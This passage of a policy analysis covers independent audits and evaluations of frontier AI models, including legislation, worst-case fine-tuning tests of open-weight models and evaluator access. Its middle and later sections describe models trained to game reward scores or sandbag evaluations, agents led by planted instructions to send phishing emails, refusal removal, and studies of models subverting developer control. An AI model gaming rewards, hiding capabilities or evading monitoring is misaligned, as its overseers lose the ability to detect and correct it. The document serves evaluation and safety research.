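The main federal bill is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. It was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. The bill has two kinds of outside check.

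The bill would require annual compliance audits of companies that, over the past three years, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development, including some well-funded start-ups that Illinois exempts. Much of the wording matches the Illinois act, but the bill gives auditors access to personnel and systems as well as documents.

Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would face a tougher check. They would have to hire an "independent verification organization", a private body licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether their risk management is adequate. The company in the pathogen example could pass the compliance audit and fail this one, because the verifier could reject the written test itself.

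The verifier would report at least every six months, sending each report to the government and the company at the same time. It would also have to describe any material limits on its access. It could lose its licence if a model it had verified failed to meet the required standard, unless it had already identified the problem, recommended an adequate fix and been ignored. This rule would give verifiers a strong reason to look for problems, but it might also encourage them to list every conceivable problem to protect themselves.

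Fathom, which supports the bill, argues that competing verifiers can improve their methods without waiting for Congress. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation praises the bill for keeping detailed technical standards out of the law. But the bill's own standard is very broad. A company's safeguards are acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model has a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a million deaths, which is 100 deaths on average. If a verifier believed the model's medical uses would save 200 lives, it could approve the model. Many people would reject that trade-off, and both estimates would be little better than guesses.

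To allow for the shortage of auditors, the bill would also delay the duty to hire a verifier until a year after the government licensed the first one with capacity to take a client. PRIA, a policy-tracking service, reports that the Government Accountability Office would monitor whether the market had enough capacity.

Anthropic circulated its own draft bill in Congress, and Politico published it in October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess a laboratory and its models. Laboratories could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the draft would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing its assessment.

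In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) objects that evaluators could certify themselves and that the department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of the think tank LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and "least bothersome" audits. His criticism also applies to Illinois, which doesn't license auditors either. Competition is safer under the FRONTIER Act because a verifier could lose its business for doing poor work.

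| | Illinois act | FRONTIER Act: compliance audit | FRONTIER Act: verifier | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main question | Did the company meet its duties and follow its framework? | Did it follow its framework? | Is its risk management adequate? | Do its models and practices pose catastrophic risks? |
| Approval of the auditor | None | None | Government licence | Registration only |
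| Minimum frequency | Yearly | Yearly | Every six months | Periodic |
| What the government receives | Redacted report from the company | Redacted report from the company | Report directly from the verifier | Warning of an imminent risk within 72 hours |

The proposals also differ on what happens after a bad finding. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department could issue an emergency order to suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to BillTrack50. Under Anthropic's draft, the department would have to persuade a federal court, which would not defer to it or to the evaluators. A court hearing protects companies from arbitrary orders but takes time. Hashim notes that the draft requires the court to consider the harm from blocking a model but not the harm from leaving it available. He does think the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company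 security and on models that escape containment.

Both proposals would override state frontier AI laws, so either could stop the Illinois audit before or soon after it begins. After the criticism, Anthropic said its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

### Auditing an open developer

*Frontier AI Auditing* deals mainly with closed models, but much of its approach also works for open developers. It recommends auditing a whole company, including its models, computing hardware and governance, because a finding about one product can be misleading. A flagship model may be well protected while a partner has an early version with fewer safeguards. A company may guard its public API but leave stored weights exposed.

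Before an open developer publishes a model, an auditor could examine how staff filtered the training data, whether they tested the model with its refusals removed, and who had the power to stop the release. The auditor could also check that the weights were secure until publication and search the computing records for undisclosed models. If the developer also runs a hosted service, as Alibaba does, the auditor could inspect its filters and abuse monitoring as it would at a closed company.

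An open release makes it easier for an auditor to confirm that the company tested the same model it released. The auditor can compare a digital fingerprint of the tested file with that of the public one. With a hosted model, the auditor may have to rely on statistical comparisons of the model's answers or on access to the company's servers.

After a developer releases a model's weights, the auditor can still examine the developer's records but can no longer see how most people run the model. It cannot check whether they use the recommended filters, how many copies exist or what people ask private copies to do. People can also alter the model, so there is no single system in use for the auditor to certify. It can study the altered versions that people publish, but not those they keep to themselves.

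Audit findings also go out of date differently for open-weight models. The published weights never change, so measurements of them remain true, but the conclusion that the model is safe may become false if someone finds a cheaper way to remove its refusals or connects it to a new tool that makes it more capable.

The Illinois act leaves some uncertainty about modified models. An earlier amendment from the Illinois General Assembly would have counted an unaffiliated person who modified a model as a frontier developer if the modified version met the definition, but the final text omits this wording. The original developer's framework has to cover only its own models, so an auditor would probably not hold the developer responsible for every modified version. The auditor could still ask whether the developer had considered likely modifications before release, if the developer had committed to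 this in its framework.

The timing of an audit matters more for an open developer than for a closed one. If a company publishes weights in February and the auditor discovers in November that staff skipped a promised test, the company can no longer recall the model. An annual audit gives much less protection against a bad open release unless the auditor also reviews the decision before publication, which Illinois does not require.

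The FRONTIER Act names the release of weights as an example of a "substantial modification" to a model. If a company had offered a model only through an API, and releasing the weights required a new assessment of catastrophic risk, the company would have to publish a new report by the time it released them.

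## Testing an open-weight model before release

Because an open release cannot be undone, the most important tests of an open-weight model happen beforehand. Testers have to judge the model by what it could do after other people have altered it, whereas the developer of a closed model can reasonably test it together with its filters and monitoring.

Two OpenAI releases from 2025 illustrate the difference between closed and open models. In July the company released ChatGPT Agent, a closed product that it treated as having "High" biological capability, its term for the ability to give beginners meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI could release it because the company controlled the safeguards around it. When OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss in August, it investigated whether an attacker could raise the model to the High level.

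Developers of earlier open-weight models often reported how reliably the model refused dangerous requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI researchers object that this measures only the version the developer released. On one set of written questions about biological threats, gpt-oss scored zero because it always refused. After the researchers altered the model, it scored above the expert benchmark of about 20%.

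Testers can't rely on typical users lacking the skill to remove a model's safeguards. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that a professional team can remove them once and republish the result for people who couldn't have done it themselves. It also cites evidence that the gap in dangerous ability between models with and without safeguards widens as models get larger. If so, tests of the intact version will become more misleading over time.

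### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI imagined an attacker who had technical skill, good training software, relevant data and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. Its researchers then took the attacker's role and trained two versions of the larger gpt-oss model. They trained one to comply with any request and be as capable as possible in biology, and the other to be as capable as possible at hacking.

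For biology, the researchers compared the altered model with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already judged to be below High. For hacking, they compared it only with o3. The benchmarks below come from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) and the researchers' paper.

| Test | Benchmark | Altered gpt-oss |
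|---|---|---|
| Written questions on biological threats | About 20%, experts | Above |
| Virology troubleshooting | 40%, average human score | Above |
| Obscure laboratory knowledge, multiple choice | 63%, a strong expert; 80%, the experts' most common answers | Between the two |
| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | 42%, the median expert | Below |
| Finding errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4%, a strong expert | Below |
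| Professional-level hacking puzzles | o3's score | 3 points below |
| Attacks on five simulated networks | o3's score, 0% without hints | 0% without hints |

The altered model was within about a point of o3 on obscure laboratory knowledge. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, ran four more tests with OpenAI. On average the altered model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528. It generally beat the other open-weight models, usually by a small margin, but had a clear lead in finding errors in unpublished procedures. OpenAI concluded that neither altered version reached High. Wallace and colleagues accepted that the release might add a small amount of biological risk, but did not think it would significantly advance what open models could do.

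The second conclusion is more convincing. The researchers altered only their own model, although an attacker could alter the rival models too, so the comparison probably exaggerates gpt-oss's lead. The finding that the model stayed below High is less certain. The researchers had fairly little specialised training data, used simple tools, and did not try to restore the dangerous material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data, so a better attacker might have got more out of the model. Most of the biology tests were also harmless stand-ins, which a model could fail for reasons that wouldn't stop a real attacker.

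### What the outside reviewers could check

METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang reviewed the method before the release. They saw an early draft of the paper and unpublished details of the training data, and had an hour to question the authors. OpenAI reports that the reviewers made 22 recommendations and that it acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they marked as urgent. In one substantial change, OpenAI added the test based on unpublished procedures, whose answers a model could not have found online.

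METR, which made 17 of the 22 recommendations, gives a more reserved account. METR (2025) considers five of its six urgent requests implemented and the sixth, for clear criteria for classifying a model as High, only partly addressed. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but it did not share them or explain how it had chosen them. Outsiders can therefore see that the altered model scored below several expert benchmarks, but they can't check whether it stayed below OpenAI's thresholds.

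OpenAI also kept the review narrow. It was a useful check on the method, but much less than an audit of the decision to release the model. OpenAI asked for suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days, and did not ask METR whether publishing the weights was a good idea. The review did not consider that a biology company with more resources might retrain the model for legitimate research and publish the result. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its account to OpenAI for approval. METR removed one reference to an earlier draft at OpenAI's request, though it says its conclusions did not change.

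### Tests since gpt-oss

Tse and colleagues still used the gpt-oss experiment as their example of worst-case testing in November 2026. Government institutes have since measured how far open models such as GLM-5.2 trail closed ones, but those comparisons don't measure how dangerous a determined attacker could make the open models.

The Chinese company Z.AI took a more gradual approach with GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Citing the risk of misuse, it first let vetted security partners test the model in controlled settings. It then offered wider access, including through an API, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Casper and colleagues favour such staged releases because they let a developer discover unexpected uses while it can still change its plans. Tse and colleagues, who include Z.AI staff, describe the sequence but give no test scores, so their account doesn't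 help an outsider judge whether publishing the weights was safe.

The gpt-oss result is too old to be reassuring about current models. Wallace and colleagues warned in 2025 that if progress continued at a similar pace, even small open models might reach the High capability level. In February 2026, according to Zhang, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that its closed Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. Open models were only a few months behind, so their developers would soon have had the same difficulty, but without Anthropic's ability to cut off a suspicious user.

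### Marginal risk

Marginal risk, the standard that NTIA applied to open weights in 2024, comes down to a subtraction:

marginal risk = risk if the developer releases the model − risk if it does not.

Suppose that in January a developer recruits groups of beginners to attempt a harmless laboratory task. The success rate is 15% with ordinary tools, 30% with the best open-weight model already available, and 45% with an altered version of the developer's new model. The developer will publish the new model only if it adds no more than 5 percentage points to the rate for the best available open-weight model. It adds 15 points, so it fails.

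In March a rival publishes a model with which 43% of beginners succeed. The first developer's unchanged model would now add only 2 percentage points, so it passes. This is partly reasonable, because an attacker who couldn't get the first developer's model would use the rival's instead. But it also means that the least cautious developer sets the standard for everyone else, and a cautious developer can pass by waiting for a rival to release a similar model first.

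During the gpt-oss tests, OpenAI first compared its model mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, and SecureBio found that the altered gpt-oss generally did better. Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out before the tests ended. OpenAI added them to the comparison and found them competitive with the altered gpt-oss, which strengthened its case that the release would add little.

The result also depends on which capabilities count as already available to attackers. OpenAI estimated what an attacker could already get from a closed model by using a version of o3 that did not refuse requests. A real attacker would have to defeat o3's safeguards repeatedly without getting caught, so this comparison makes an open release look less risky than it is. A fairer comparison would count only part of what closed models can do as already available.

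Marginal risk leaves out the benefits of a release, which could include better defence. An industry letter published by Microsoft (2026) concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but argues that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' to find and fix weaknesses. This argument is stronger for cybersecurity, where a defender can use the model that found a flaw to repair it, than for biology, where a model can't manufacture and distribute a vaccine.

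### When small steps add up

The main objection to relying on marginal risk is that a series of small increases can add up to a large one. Suppose each new model in the laboratory example raises the previous best success rate by 4 percentage points. Five releases would raise the rate from 30% to 50%, even though each one passes the 5-point test. Wallace and colleagues raise this problem themselves and recommend also considering a model's absolute risk. OpenAI assessed both absolute and marginal risk by testing whether gpt-oss could reach High and whether it went beyond other open models.

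An absolute limit of 40% would have stopped the third release in that series, but it works only if every developer observes it. In the earlier example, the rival's model had already passed 40% by March, so blocking the first developer's model at 45% would have prevented little harm. A limit is most useful before anyone has crossed it, when it would stop the leading developer.

Tse and colleagues treat acceptable risk as depending partly on how well society can absorb harm, so the limit could also change. For instance, if all companies that make DNA to order checked requests for dangerous sequences, the same biological knowledge would be less dangerous, and the limit could rise. Tse and colleagues also recommend that developers periodically check whether the accumulated increase in risk calls for a different limit. That is sensible, but a developer under commercial pressure may find it easier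 to raise its limit than to cancel a release.

### Scrutiny by distance from the frontier

Tse and colleagues wrote their framework for Z.AI and Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation. The framework is voluntary and bases the level of scrutiny on how a release compares with the best closed models.

| Ability compared with the best closed models | Recommended scrutiny |
|---|---|
| Exceeds them | The most intensive testing before release, an outside audit and continuous monitoring afterwards |
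| Matches them | Standard tests and shared safety guidance |
| Falls well below them | Simplified tests and self-regulation by developers and the open-source community |

A second scale determines what the developer should do with the results. In the green zone, the risk is acceptable even from maliciously altered versions, and the developer can publish the weights. In the yellow zone, it should restrict access or release the model in stages. In the red zone, it should suspend the release. Because a developer loses control of published weights, Tse and colleagues would treat an open model as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one.

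The tiers are hard to apply to borderline cases. Tse and colleagues don't define "well below" in months or test scores, so it is unclear where they would put Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was 64 days behind when its weights were released. They also recommend continuous monitoring for the most capable releases, but acknowledge that developers can't observe how people use downloaded models. A developer could still monitor published derivatives and look for patterns of abuse on similar hosted models.

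A more serious problem is that the frontier moves. Suppose the best closed model becomes able to help beginners make a pathogen in January, and its developer contains the danger with filters and account bans. An open model reaches the same level in July. By then the best closed model is far ahead, so the open model counts as trailing and gets a simplified test, even though it has the same dangerous ability without the filters and account bans. The red zone should still catch it, but only if the simplified test can detect the danger.

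Özcan and colleagues avoid this problem in *Beyond the Binary* (written in July 2025, reissued in February 2026) by basing their tiers on evidence that a model is safe, not on its rank. They want government AI safety institutes to develop risk thresholds and test methods. Models below the thresholds could remain fully open. If a model above them was still scientifically valuable, its developer would either restrict downloads to approved researchers, much as UK Biobank does with medical data, or let researchers use the model in a controlled environment without getting the weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models might never be safe to open to most of the world.

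This approach matches the level of danger more closely, but it depends on thresholds that nobody has agreed on. Letting approved researchers download the weights is also risky, because any one of them could make the restricted release public by leaking the weights. Testing in a controlled environment is safer, but it rules out some of the independent work that makes open weights useful.

### The cost of taking the lead

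Tiers based on distance from the frontier spare developers that trail it and put the heaviest burden on an open developer that overtakes the closed leaders. The delay matters more to that developer than the expense. The auditing proposal described earlier estimates that a moderately thorough audit would cost $1 million or more and take several months of work. If an open developer finished its model one month ahead of the closed leaders and the audit took three months, it would probably be behind again by the time it could release the model.

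The leading open developer would pay for an audit, while open competitors that caught up later would get a simpler test. A rival that reached the same level three months after the leader published its weights would add little marginal risk, and would probably also count as trailing the newest closed models.

A company could respond by deliberately keeping its open models a little behind. If it makes both open and closed models, it could keep its best one closed and publish the weights of a weaker one, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Many companies already have commercial reasons to do this, so the tiers would reinforce an existing practice. They would matter more to a start-up that wanted to build its reputation on the best open model in the world.

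Companies that stand to gain from the rules have been active in the debate. Z.AI's GLM-5.2 was several months behind the best closed models at hacking, so a company like Z.AI has an interest in light rules for developers behind the frontier. Closed developers gain if an open rival is delayed just as it becomes a serious threat. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that critics, including the Trump administration adviser David Sacks, think scrutiny of open models could become regulatory capture. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that open models are harder to keep safe, which could be true even though he has a commercial interest in saying so.

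A developer's position in the race is a poor substitute for measuring danger, although there is good reason to test the leader most carefully, since its release is the one that gives attackers something new. A better rule would require a short worst-case test of every large open model and a full evaluation of any that came near an absolute limit, whether or not it led the field. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) suggests that researchers record how informative and how costly each test is, so that a regulator can choose the least burdensome of those that work equally well. Developers could also start some of the testing during training and share the cost of methods they all use.

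### Open weights in return for antitrust protection

The tiers would discourage a leading company from publishing weights. The Manhattan Institute's proposal would encourage publication by offering antitrust protection in return for scheduled, independently evaluated open releases. The institute argues that customers choose Chinese models partly because American releases are one-offs that nobody can plan around.

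How much the laboratories would give up for antitrust protection depends on how much they need it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) presents a debate over whether existing law already leaves enough room for genuine safety cooperation. Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, support a bill to keep legal uncertainty from deterring legitimate security work. If they are right, a laboratory might accept some obligations in return for clarity. But a company that can already share warnings about stolen weights has little reason to publish a valuable model in exchange for permission to share them.

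A broader exemption would benefit the companies more but would be riskier for everyone else. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for protection that would let them coordinate a slowdown of AI development. Such an agreement might improve safety, but it could also protect the leading companies from competition with each other. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", which suggests it expects the second result, and Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call it a ruse. Some senators are more sympathetic and tried to add an exemption to a defence bill, as Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*.

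Under this schedule, if a laboratory lost its protection whenever a model failed the evaluation, it would press the evaluators for a pass. If failure had no consequences, a laboratory that preferred to stay closed could keep submitting models it expected to fail. When a model fails, the best solution is probably to require the laboratory to release a smaller or older one that passes. *Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (2025) proposes requiring small models from the start. These should be safer to publish but would compete less effectively with the best Chinese models.

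Regular releases would also make it harder to prevent risk from building up in small steps. Each scheduled model might go only slightly beyond what people could already download, so all of them would pass a test of marginal risk alone. Evaluators would need an absolute limit on risk and the authority to interrupt the schedule, perhaps for years.

Hosting companies and businesses that build on open models would get a steady supply of good weights, but an independent American open developer such as Reflection would have to compete with free models from much richer companies, released on a timetable designed to attract its customers. The laboratories would also give outsiders unlimited use of models they keep closed partly to prevent distillation, one of the threats they want to cooperate against.

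Offering developers protection in exchange for releasing weights is worth considering if the protection covers only specific security work and the evaluators can refuse a release without penalty. But the leading laboratories might well decline protection that narrow. The offer would probably appeal most to companies such as Meta that already publish some of their weights, and would add fewer new releases than hoped.

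## What access outside researchers need to check a claim

An evaluator can stop a dangerous release only if it finds the danger beforehand, which depends on what the developer lets it see. The access it needs depends on the claim. An ordinary user account is enough to check a model's score on a public test, but not to find out whether the company skipped a test it had promised to run.

### Five kinds of access

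With black-box access, a tester can only send inputs and read outputs. That is enough to run question sets and try to get around refusals, but it is a weak way to find rare behaviour. If a model refuses n similar requests in a row, the tester can be 95% confident that it complies with fewer than about 3/n of such requests, so 300 refusals put the limit at about 1%. A model that complies once in 1,000 requests would refuse all 300 about 74% of the time, but would still answer about 1,000 of every million dangerous requests.

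Some testers also get extra outputs, such as the probabilities a language model calculates for every possible next token. With these, a tester may learn from one request that there is a 0.1% chance of an answer starting with "Sure". Without the probabilities, the tester would need about 700 requests to have an even chance of seeing such an answer at least once. Another useful output is the raw reasoning that many models write before they answer, which may include a remark that the request looks like a test. Competitors value these outputs too. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used an interface that exposed probabilities to recover one layer of two small OpenAI models for less than $20.

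Testers have more control if they can fine-tune a model through an interface. The tester uploads examples, and the developer uses them to fine-tune a copy of the model on its own servers, so the weights never leave the company. The tester then queries the copy.

White-box access lets a tester inspect and alter the model's weights. The tester can read the internal values the model computes as it processes a sentence, switch off parts of the model, or calculate which change to a question would most increase the chance of a harmful answer.

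The last kind of access is to documents, logs and staff. It covers what the company did, which the model itself can't reveal.

### Why black-box tests are not enough

*Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) makes the best-known argument for deeper access. Testers who can only query a model can try just a tiny share of possible inputs, and when it fails they can't see why, so they can't predict where else it will fail. White-box methods, which examine the model's internals, search for failures more efficiently and can help explain them. The paper also argues that auditors should get documents and other information about how the developer built the model. It suggests that auditors could run white-box tools on the developer's servers, which would give them most of the benefit without a copy of the weights.

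Later experiments mostly support this argument. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the scoring system used in its training, then asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. The three teams with the weights and training data succeeded, and the team with only black-box access failed. Four teams is a small sample, and the experiment doesn't separate the value of the weights from that of the data.

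Hidden abilities are harder to find than the 2024 paper might suggest. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which one team trained models to do badly on purpose and another tried to identify them. Black-box tests failed because the models imitated weaker ones convincingly. Examining the models' internals worked better, but not reliably. Permission to retrain the models was more useful, because fine-tuning on a single correct example restored the full ability of the underperforming ones. It also improved some of the honest models, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been hiding anything.

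The available tests can be too easy for a model even when it isn't hiding anything. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 through an API on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's ability. METR concluded that the model probably couldn't automate research projects lasting several weeks, but based this partly on past trends and a little extra information from Anthropic.

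Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) raises a different objection, about timing. Outsiders have usually tested the final version of a model shortly before release. By then staff may have used earlier versions for months, and a misaligned model (one with aims its developer did not intend) could have interfered with the training of its successor. Downloadable weights don't solve this, because most developers publish only the finished model.

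### Which claims need which access

The table gives the least access that provides a meaningful test of each claim. More access would usually make the test stronger.

| Claim | Least access needed | What this access exposes | Do downloadable weights provide it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model gets a stated benchmark score | Inputs and outputs, with the exact version and settings | Very little | Yes, if the developer publishes the settings |
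| The model refuses dangerous requests | Inputs and outputs, with permission to attempt misuse | Dangerous answers and the tricks that produce them | Yes for the model, but not for a hosted service's filters |
| The model has no hidden dangerous capability | Permission to retrain | The capability itself, and how to bring it out | Yes, for the released version |
| The company follows its safety framework | Documents, logs and staff | Security details, research methods and unreleased plans | No |

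Rerunning a benchmark can confirm a model's score but not what the score means. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites an analysis in which 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks had become poor at distinguishing the top models. It also cites a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. To check whether a model had already seen the questions, a tester needs to search its training data, which neither an API nor a download of the model normally provides.

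No test can fully confirm the claim about hidden capabilities, unlike the other three claims. A tester can say only that a certain amount of retraining, with certain data and tools, did not bring out the capability.

### Testing DeepSeek without permission

The US government's tests of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek show what outsiders can do with downloaded weights. For *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (2025), CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. The 19 benchmarks included public tests and private ones that CAISI built with universities and other agencies.

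In one set of tests, CAISI planted malicious instructions in material read by agents, AI systems that carry out tasks such as handling email. Agents based on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow the instructions as those based on leading American models, and some sent phishing emails or ran malware in the simulations. When testers used a common method of getting around refusals, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The best American model also solved over 20% more of the software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

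DeepSeek could not veto, edit or delay these findings. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which promotes American industry, so readers have some reason to suspect bias. But others can repeat the public tests on the same weights, which is a better safeguard than trusting CAISI.

The comparison of refusals may be slightly unfair because closed American models can have separate filters as well as trained refusals, but it is still informative for a business that plans to run the weights itself.

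### Limiting what outsiders see

A closed developer can reduce the risk of leaks without refusing access altogether, for example by letting researchers submit a program instead of taking data away. The developer checks the program, runs it on its own servers and returns only an approved result. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model's internal activations differ between tests and real use. A model with 100 layers of 10,000 activations each would produce a billion activations while reading 1,000 tokens, but the researcher may need only the accuracy with which a simple classifier tells the two situations apart. However, the developer learns what the researcher is looking for and can reject an awkward query. A public log of rejected queries would help. Secure hardware and cryptographic proofs could reduce the need to trust whoever runs the program.

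A company can require outsiders to read documents on its premises without making copies, as Illinois allows for audits. It can also restrict the most sensitive material to a few people. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, and only the researchers directly involved learn about unreleased models, which they discuss by codename. Such secrecy leaves fewer colleagues able to spot a mistake.

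*Frontier AI Auditing* also suggests that an AI system could summarise material too sensitive for auditors to read. Auditors would then have to trust the summary, so this method is better suited to finding relevant records than to settling a disputed claim. The paper recommends giving the full audit report to the company's board and sometimes to regulators, while the public gets a summary or a redacted version. This protects secrets, but the public has to rely on people who have seen the full report.

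### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Early outside evaluators had few rights. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* explains that METR worked on GPT-4 and an early Claude model under a nondisclosure agreement, without the access needed for a proper evaluation or the right to tell outsiders what it found. Access had improved by early 2026. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning.

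Anthropic went further in October, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had "employee-like access". According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six people received company equipment and workspace. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require some redactions but cannot veto METR's conclusions. Anthropic's other evaluators, including SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, have less access and narrower rights to publish.

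OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access in September. What followed was more limited. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations on November 16:

- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert their developers' control and whether OpenAI would notice.
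- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a form of training in which a model learns from scores on its attempts.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training.

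| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Employee-like access for risk assessments | Agreed questions and agreed materials for each assessor |
| Publication | METR publishes, with no veto for Anthropic | Assessors publish, but Transluce can't report results for internal-only models |
| Redaction | Anthropic can remove sensitive information; METR can disclose whether this affected its findings | OpenAI can have confidential information removed; Apollo and Transluce can explain the effect |
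| Delay | METR published its first study a week after its stay ended | OpenAI can request a delay |

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides on each request for more access, though Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. The most serious restriction is that Transluce may not publish results for internal-only models, because the public has no other way to test them. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings.

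Interviews are also less useful to the public when the evaluator can't publish everything it hears. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's terms, which let it publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose that. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain such limits as essential. The right is useful because readers who know that a company blocked a question can discount the conclusion.

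Mowshowitz praises the choice of assessors but thinks the programme falls well short of Altman's promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also describes it as much more restrictive than promised. Mowshowitz adds that Goodfire's role looks like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Transluce seems more independent, since it accepts no payment for the pilot beyond computing costs, equipment and workspace. OpenAI and Transluce plan a broader assessment after the pilot, in early 2027, which will be a better test of whether OpenAI means to keep its promise.

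### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the best available evidence of what private access changes. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides its argument about misalignment into eight claims, including that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that its safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from the kinds of misalignment it considers most plausible.

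Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked under an older agreement and based the review only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto the review or remove any part of it, but it removed nothing.

The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to consider the risk of catastrophe low as of July 2026, but their main reason differed from Anthropic's. They attributed the low risk more to the models' limited abilities than to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

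After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, the reviewers thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reader of the public version would therefore have had too much confidence in the monitoring. The examples did not change the reviewers' overall conclusion, but they made it depend more on the model's weak abilities and less on monitoring. If weak abilities keep the risk low, a more capable model could remove that protection, and safety would depend more on monitoring.

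A review based on a company's own report can catch errors in what the company included but can still miss what it left out. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report, from February 2026, on whether the company's models could automate research. It found that Anthropic's summary of a staff survey had counted a missing answer as a "no", and it criticised the survey's small sample and framing. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence from elsewhere. It would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone.

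METR had much deeper access for its next study, on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test results, computation, staffing and AI use. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

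Private material also mattered for checking Anthropic's claim about research speed. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document put the central estimate just below two and called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public statement was defensible, but it hid how close the estimate was to two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

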